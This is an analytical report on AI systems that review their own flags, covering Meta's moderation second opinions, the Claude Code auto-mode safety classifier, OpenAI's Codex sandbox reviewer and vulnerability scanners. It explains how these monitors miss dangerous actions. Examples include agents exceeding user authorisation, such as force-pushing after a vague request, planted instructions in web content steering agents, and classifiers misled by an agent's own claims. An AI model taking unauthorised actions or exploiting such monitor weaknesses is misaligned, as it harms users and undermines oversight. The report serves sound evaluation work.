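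The closest test of a second pass involves sorting research papers. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a language model decided which papers belonged in eight reviews of drug treatments. For the 22% of papers where its first answer showed uncertainty, the model reconsidered its decision in a second call, with extra information about how the paper compared with others. It changed none of those decisions. The study recommends sending uncertain papers to a person instead.

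A rate of exactly zero is surprising, because even repeating an identical call usually changes a few close decisions. Something in the second prompt may have kept the answers from changing. The result is still a reason not to assume that a review stage does anything. A service could check this in an afternoon by counting how many flags its reviewer clears, although that wouldn't establish whether the reviewer cleared the right ones.

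### When people disagree about the answer

Scoring a reviewer requires correct labels, but people often disagree about how to label language. In the French version of HateCheck, native-speaking annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful, which is why the models in the table appear to beat them. Labels also depend on who assigns them. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which annotators with more racist views tended to see less toxicity in attacks on Black people and more in African American English.

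*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared model labels with human ones on 1.25 million comments under news articles. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, flagged 22% of the comments as toxic. It flagged 65% of the comments people labelled toxic and 19% of the rest. These rates imply that about 22% of its flags matched the human labels.

Some of the other 78% are probably misreadings, but many may reflect a stricter definition of "toxic". A second call asking Haiku the same question would apply the same definition and uphold those flags. If the service wants a more tolerant standard, it has to spell that standard out or require a higher score before flagging.

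A model given detailed rules may still apply them as a looser standard. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, take the distinction between rules and standards from legal theory. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because whoever enforces it must decide what is unreasonable. They argue that Facebook's hate speech policy had come to consist mostly of rules, but that the models enforcing it apply it as a standard. A user who studies the policy may therefore be unable to predict what a model will remove. When reviewing a borderline post, the model could give a sensible reason for either verdict.

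Labelling errors most distort the most important score, the share of correct flags that a reviewer wrongly clears. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are correct and a reviewer judges every flag perfectly, but the person labelling the test mislabels 10% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. That person marks 180 flags as correct, 90 of which are actually false. The reviewer rightly clears those 90, and the test reports that it wrongly cleared half of the correct flags. A worse reviewer that made the same mistakes as the labeller would score much better.

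The labels on flags that the reviewer cleared therefore need the most checking, ideally by several people who haven't seen the verdict. If they still disagree, it makes little sense to count either verdict as an error. Kath and colleagues describe an approach in which models decide the easy cases quickly and, on the hard ones, give a human expert reasons and the relevant policy clauses rather than a verdict.

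### Meta's second opinions

In January 2025 Meta announced that it had begun using language models "to provide a second opinion on some content before we take enforcement actions" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). At the same time, it loosened its rules on hate speech and misinformation and ended automatic scanning for less severe violations. Because these models review moderation decisions on platforms with billions of users, their results would be better evidence than any benchmark.

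In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that of the millions of removals it made each day in December 2024, one or two in every ten may have been mistakes. It reported that it had cut the number of mistakes in the United States in half by the end of March 2025.

The second opinions may have contributed, but Meta changed many other things at the same time. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, gave some classifiers more information, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It also loosened its rules, so some posts that had counted as violations no longer did.

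The halving also refers to the number of mistakes, not the percentage of removals that were wrong. If a platform gets 15% of its removals wrong, cutting removals from 1,000,000 to 500,000 halves its mistakes from 150,000 to 75,000, even though its error rate stays the same. Meta did remove less in many areas, but it doesn't report how much of the improvement came from that.

Meta reports that the amount of harmful content stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. But violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people saw on Facebook to about 0.09%, which Meta attributes partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Bullying also rose slightly, which Meta attributes to a spike in March.

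According to the same report, language models also remove posts from human review queues when they are highly confident that the posts break no rules. Appeals won't reveal any harmful posts among those cleared this way.

### The claims for 2026

*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, which Meta published in March 2026, describes newer systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online. Its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. The new systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation by adults as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to hand a task to the models only after they had consistently beaten its existing methods, measured against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers. According to The Decoder, Meta plans to replace over 90% of human reviews for some types of content by the end of the year.

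Meta reports that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more actual violations. The effect on harmless posts depends on how Meta counts mistakes. Suppose people correctly remove 850 posts, wrongly remove 150 and miss another 150 violations. If only wrongful removals count as mistakes, the model correctly removes 935 posts and wrongly removes about 130, which is better on both counts. If missed violations also count, the same percentages imply about 196 wrongful removals, so users would lose more harmless posts than under human review. Meta's wording suggests that only wrongful removals count, but it is ambiguous.

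*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), an outside comparison, reached a different result. It tested models and professional reviewers on judging whether content was suitable to appear beside advertising, and the reviewers were more accurate, especially on complex cases. The models were older and had no training on Meta's decisions, so the study doesn't refute the company's claim. But it makes the average less reassuring, because complex cases, though a small part of the traffic, make up a large part of a review queue.

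*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what several Meta employees told the Guardian in November. They said the company's moderation systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said that some teams had shrunk to half their former size and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. The Decoder reports another insider's view that oversight hasn't kept pace with the rollout. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and points to its test results and users' right to appeal.

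The employees' complaint about languages fits what Sabadin and colleagues measured on other systems, although anonymous employees whose colleagues are losing their jobs are not neutral witnesses. A system can do well on average and still do badly in Arabic. Meta has had this problem before. According to a leaked document from 2020 that Kayyali cites, Meta's systems for finding terrorist content "incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time". This could mean either that 77% of the deletions were wrong or that the systems deleted 77% of the harmless posts they examined, which would be far worse.

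The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on disputed moderation decisions, responded cautiously within days of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages, but warned that models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones, and offered to assess the systems independently.

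### What outsiders cannot check

Meta doesn't state in either of its two reports how many flags received a second opinion, how many of those the model cleared, or how many of the cleared posts broke the rules. Without these numbers, outsiders can't calculate either of the error rates that matter for a review call. The reports also don't break down mistakes by language.

Outsiders cannot check the labels either. Meta trained its models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder, and tests them against reviewers' decisions, so if a model and the reviewers misread a post in the same way, the model's decision will count as correct. Independent speakers of each language could find such errors by relabelling a random sample of flags, including cleared ones, but only Meta can draw that sample.

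Outsiders can see somewhat more on Bluesky, a smaller social network. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 206,724 post labels that the network's moderation service later reversed. Many were for nudity or sexual content, and the paper suggests that automated systems applied these by mistake and the posters complained. The median time from posting to reversal was 21 hours for self-harm labels and more than six weeks for spam labels. These figures leave out users who never complained, and they can't show how many of the reversed labels were correct.

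## Published results from AI products that review their own flags

Meta hasn't published error rates for its second opinions, but Anthropic has for Claude Code, its coding agent. In March 2026, it reported how often an automated check on the agent's commands was wrong before and after a review by the same model.

### One command, read twice

Claude Code normally asked users to approve each command or file change. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people stop paying close attention after many of them. In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, a model decides instead.

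Most actions don't reach that model. Claude Code automatically allows searches, which can't change anything, and edits inside the user's project, which are easy to inspect and undo. System commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, which in March ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its policy has more than twenty rules on what to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk or skipping a required check.

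The flagging call gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The review call then processes the same input again with reasoning. If the review call upholds the flag, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user.

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

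| Test set | Error measured | Flagging call alone | After review | Flags cleared by the review call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 actions were harmless, the flagging call wrongly blocked about 850, and the review call cleared about 810 of those. The flagging call caught 93.4% of the overreaching actions, and 83% were still blocked after review, so the review call cleared about 11% of the overreaching actions that had been caught. It also cleared 39 of the 982 leaks that the flagging call had caught, or about 4%.

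Auto mode would interrupt people much more often without the review. At the false-positive rate of 8.5% without it, false positives alone would use up a session's 20 blocks after about 235 harmless commands on average. At the 0.4% rate with the review, this would take about 5,000.

Adding the review call probably also works better than making the flagging call less cautious. If the flagging call's scores for dangerous and harmless actions follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 83% of the overreaching actions would block about 2.7% of harmless ones, nearly seven times as many as remain blocked after the review.

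The table can't show whether two calls make better decisions than one careful call. Auto mode blocks an action only if both calls flag it, so the reasoning call on its own should miss no more than 17% of the overreaching actions, though it might block slightly more harmless ones. Anthropic uses the quick call first mainly because reasoning about every action would cost more. The results therefore don't show whether a model can correct flags that it raised only after careful thought.

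The figures for overreaching actions are rough because they come from only 52 actions. The 17% miss rate is nine actions, and the review call seems to have caused only five or six of those misses. The review call's true rate of clearing flags on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to a little over 20%. The flagging call's 6.6% miss rate isn't a whole number of actions out of 52. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the figure may be an average over repeated runs.

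Both miss rates may also be too low. Anthropic tuned the flagging call on the same 52 actions, so the call may miss more on new ones. The actions came from sessions where an employee refused the command or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a model might also miss more often.

Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous commands are and how much damage they do. If 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous (an invented figure), the review clears about 780 harmless commands for each dangerous one it lets through. A false block usually means the agent has to retry once. The review is therefore worthwhile if the typical dangerous command deletes a few hours' work, but perhaps not if it deletes a company's customer database.

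### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history of the code on the server. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In another, the user had approved a similar action once before. This explanation presumably describes the review call's mistakes, because a one-word answer leaves no reasoning to examine.

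It also fits the difference between the two sets of dangerous actions. The review call cleared 4% of the artificial leaks and 11% of the real overreaching actions. An attempt to send passwords to an unknown website rarely follows anything that sounds like permission, whereas the overreaching actions grew out of something a user had asked for. Reasoning lets the model find legitimate exceptions, which is how it corrects false flags, but it can also lead the model to a bad excuse.

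A user's messages can lead the review call to clear correct flags. When Anthropic hid those messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The review call needs the same messages to clear false flags.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because a claim such as "this target is definitely agent-owned" could mislead it. Anthropic also withholds the output of the agent's tools, since a web page or file can contain instructions planted by an attacker. But without that output, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

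Rewording the prompt either didn't stop the classifier from misreading consent or did more harm than good. By August, Anthropic had changed the classifier's rules and the evidence it uses. Under the new rules, the classifier should never approve some actions, including sending secrets outside the company. Users who want such an action have to run it themselves or leave auto mode, so the classifier no longer has to judge whether they agreed to it.

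The classifier now also receives facts that don't depend on what the agent says. These include whether the destination is public or private when code is about to leave the user's machine, and what would be lost when a command could discard unsaved changes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the strengthened version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic didn't publish a new false-positive rate with these results, so outsiders can't tell how many more harmless commands the stronger classifier blocks.

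### Testers who approve almost everything

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It based its case partly on an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

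The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Both stopped 137 commands, auto mode alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped only six, and neither stopped the other 110. If the testers had reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, and had been just as attentive, the number stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943.

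Tiredness or habit seems to explain part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Even 17% is low, so most testers weren't reading closely at the start either. They also had nothing of their own at risk. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests people can review carefully when asked less often about larger decisions.

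The experiment is good evidence that auto mode beats a person clicking through a long series of requests, but not that it beats a careful person who knows the project. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who approve each action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that refused every request would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would need to include how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode each blocked. Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials make the 89% look more precise than it is.

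The result combines both stages, which is a larger obstacle to judging the review call. The flagging call may have missed all 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, or the review call may have cleared most of them. The planted commands may also have been easier to catch than real overreach, because someone inserted them into the session. A command that arises from the user's own request is more likely to come with something that looks like consent.

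### Grading the flagged sessions with another model

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, using flagged sessions from May and June 2026 that a model had re-graded for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database.

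The grader had to judge whether the user really asked for the action, which is the question auto mode's review call most often gets wrong. If the two models misread consent in the same way, the grades will exaggerate auto mode's benefit. Suppose agents attempt 100 serious, unrequested actions under each system. In 60 cases nothing suggests consent, and in the other 40 the user said something vague like "clean up the PR". Under manual approval, people approve all 100. Auto mode blocks the 60 and allows the 40, so it cuts the harm by 60%. A grader that also mistakes the vague remarks for consent would count 60 harmful actions under manual approval and none under auto mode.

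This is the worst case. A grader that sees the whole session, including its consequences, may judge consent better than a classifier that sees only the messages and commands. People who don't know which system a session used could test this by grading a sample of the same sessions. Anthropic reports no such check.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, both modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. That could happen if, for instance, a blocked command made flagging more likely. Users also chose their mode rather than being randomly assigned one, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

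Counts of blocked commands are even weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". False positives alone could produce that figure, because at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless commands has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

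### When a rule or a probe raises the flag

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where most commands need no approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and either approves each request or denies it and gives a reason. An action is flagged because it would cross the boundary, so a fixed rule replaces the first model's judgement.

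The reviewer approves about 99% of these requests, and OpenAI reports that sessions stop to wait for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The approval rate doesn't show whether the reviews are accurate. People approve 97% of requests in Claude Code, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users aren't reading the requests. A reviewer that approves 99% could be just as careless, or it could be right because almost all the requests are harmless.

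There is some outside evidence that Auto-review stops real harm. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test how often hidden instructions in web pages and other content made an agent do something harmful. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the attacks worked 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% when Auto-review was on. But Anthropic sells a competing product, and it notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

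In January 2026, Anthropic described a different system for chat. It screens every exchange with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. If the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier reads both the user's message and the model's reply, and the system combines the two scores to make a final decision. This adds about 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the previous system.

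The two judges use different evidence, and Anthropic found that each detects things the other misses. Their errors should therefore overlap less than those of one model reading the same text twice. Combining the scores outside any prompt also prevents the first verdict from anchoring the second.

Anthropic's announcement reports that the system refused 0.05% of "harmless queries" during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives the figure as 0.05% of "production traffic", which counts correct refusals too. If the system refused 500 of a million queries and 100 of those were harmful, it wrongly refused only 400. Both sources report a figure for the whole system, so it doesn't show how many of the probe's false flags the stronger classifier cleared, or how many correct flags it cleared.

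### Scanners that try to disprove their own findings

Claude Security, a product that searches a company's code for weaknesses, comes closer to a model reviewing its own flags. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the model re-examines each finding "to prove or disprove it" before anyone at that company sees it. The page gives no error rates for this step.

Users can also correct the scanner. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, they can describe how they run their software and which risks they accept, and can dismiss a finding as a false positive. A dismissed finding won't reappear in later scans, even if the flaw is real. A finding marked as fixed, however, reopens if the scanner detects the flaw again.

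*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers searched open-source software for flaws. They had copies of the model study a program, run it to check suspected flaws, and write reports with instructions for reproducing each one. They then gave each report to another copy and asked, "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?"

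This prompt presents the report in a new conversation, as something a user has received. The same arrangement removed self-attribution bias in the experiments on software patches. The wording is less neutral, because "please confirm" encourages the model to uphold the finding and "interesting" encourages it to reject real but minor bugs. Carlini and colleagues wanted to filter out minor bugs, but as a result, a rejection doesn't show whether the model thought the report was false or the bug was unimportant.

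For some kinds of flaw, this final opinion matters little because a tool has already shown whether the bug is real. AddressSanitizer, for example, detects when a running program uses memory it shouldn't. When an earlier Claude model sent 112 bugs of this kind to Firefox's developers, all proved real. Flaws in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong user read a file, often have no equivalent test.

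### What experts found among the surviving reports

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. These firms try to reproduce each flaw, so their verdicts are much better evidence than a second model's opinion.

The 94.2% precision doesn't apply to the 31,590 findings that the firms haven't reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample. The 94.2% also can't be credited to the model's self-review. Anthropic doesn't report what share of findings were real before that step, so the review could have raised precision from 50% or from 93%.

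"Real" also covers more than a developer might expect. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the developers are unlikely to fix. With a stricter definition, the results look worse:

| Findings checked | Who checked them | What counted as correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,376 reviewed by November 2026 | Outside firms | A real flaw | 94.2% |
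| 1,752 that the model rated high or critical, by May 2026 | Mostly outside firms | A real flaw | 90.6% |
| The same 1,752 | Mostly outside firms | A real flaw of high or critical severity | 62.4% |
| 5 in the program curl | Its developers | A real security vulnerability | 20% |

The middle two rows come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the last comes from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Three of the five curl reports were false positives, and another described an ordinary bug with no security risk. Five reports are too few to contradict the larger figures, but they show how the result can change when the program's maintainers do the checking.

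Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, doubts Anthropic's figures partly because its public record listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). That argument is weak because a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean a false positive. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when someone edits the entry's details. Real flaws can also remain unfixed for a long time.

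His figures on severity are harder to dismiss. Among findings that both Claude and the software's developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the developers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The samples differ, and developers may judge their own software more leniently than outsiders do. But in May, the outside firms also confirmed the high or critical rating for only about 69% of the flaws that proved real. The model seems better at judging whether a flaw exists than how severe it is.

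OpenAI has published less about how many of its scanner's findings are real. The scanner, Codex Security, tests possible flaws in a sandbox when it can. OpenAI reports that false-positive rates fell by more than 50% during early trials, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so they could have fallen from 80% to 35% or from 4% to 1.5%.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (June 2026) reports that engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. One of their systems put each possible flaw through two separate checks for false positives. The engineers still reviewed every security issue by hand before reporting it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "produce a high volume of false positives". OpenAI doesn't report what share of the findings that passed both checks were real.

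Trail of Bits engineers report in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that general-purpose checks for false positives help "only to a point". They found that documents about the particular project helped most, especially when a file listed which ones the model should consult. For one cryptography library, the project's security documentation was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. Without guidance on severity, the models tended to rate everything as critical.

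### The real flaws that a model discards

The experts saw only the flags that the model upheld, so their figures don't include real flaws that it discarded. For scanners, the number of discarded flaws could be large. When models made the final decision on bug warnings with known answers, some dismissed more than a third of the real bugs.

Discarding some real flaws can be deliberate. For its code-review tool, OpenAI accepted "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for fewer false alarms. It wants each reported bug to be worth the developer's time, which it expresses as

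P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here C_saved is what the developer saves if the bug is real, C_verification is the cost of checking the report, and C_false alarm is the further damage if it is wrong. A report is worth making when this is above zero, so the probability that the bug is real must exceed

(C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

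Suppose checking a report takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour. If fixing the bug early saves ten hours, the tool should report it when the probability that it is real is above about 10%. If fixing it early saves only one hour, the probability must be above 67%. The tool should then discard a minor bug that is 60% likely to be real, even though most flags with that probability are correct.

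A model that overrates severity will apply the wrong threshold. If it mistakes the one-hour bug for a ten-hour bug, it will report the bug when it is only 15% likely to be real, and developers will receive nearly six false alarms for every real bug of that kind.

The outside firms could measure how many real flaws a scanner discards by reviewing a random sample of discarded findings without knowing the model's verdict. They would need to record separately whether each flaw is real and whether it matters, since a check for "real and interesting" discards some real bugs on purpose. An easier method would compare repeated scans of the same code, which can give different results. If one scan discards a finding that another keeps, and an expert then confirms the finding, the first scan discarded a correct flag. This method would miss any flaw that the model discards every time.
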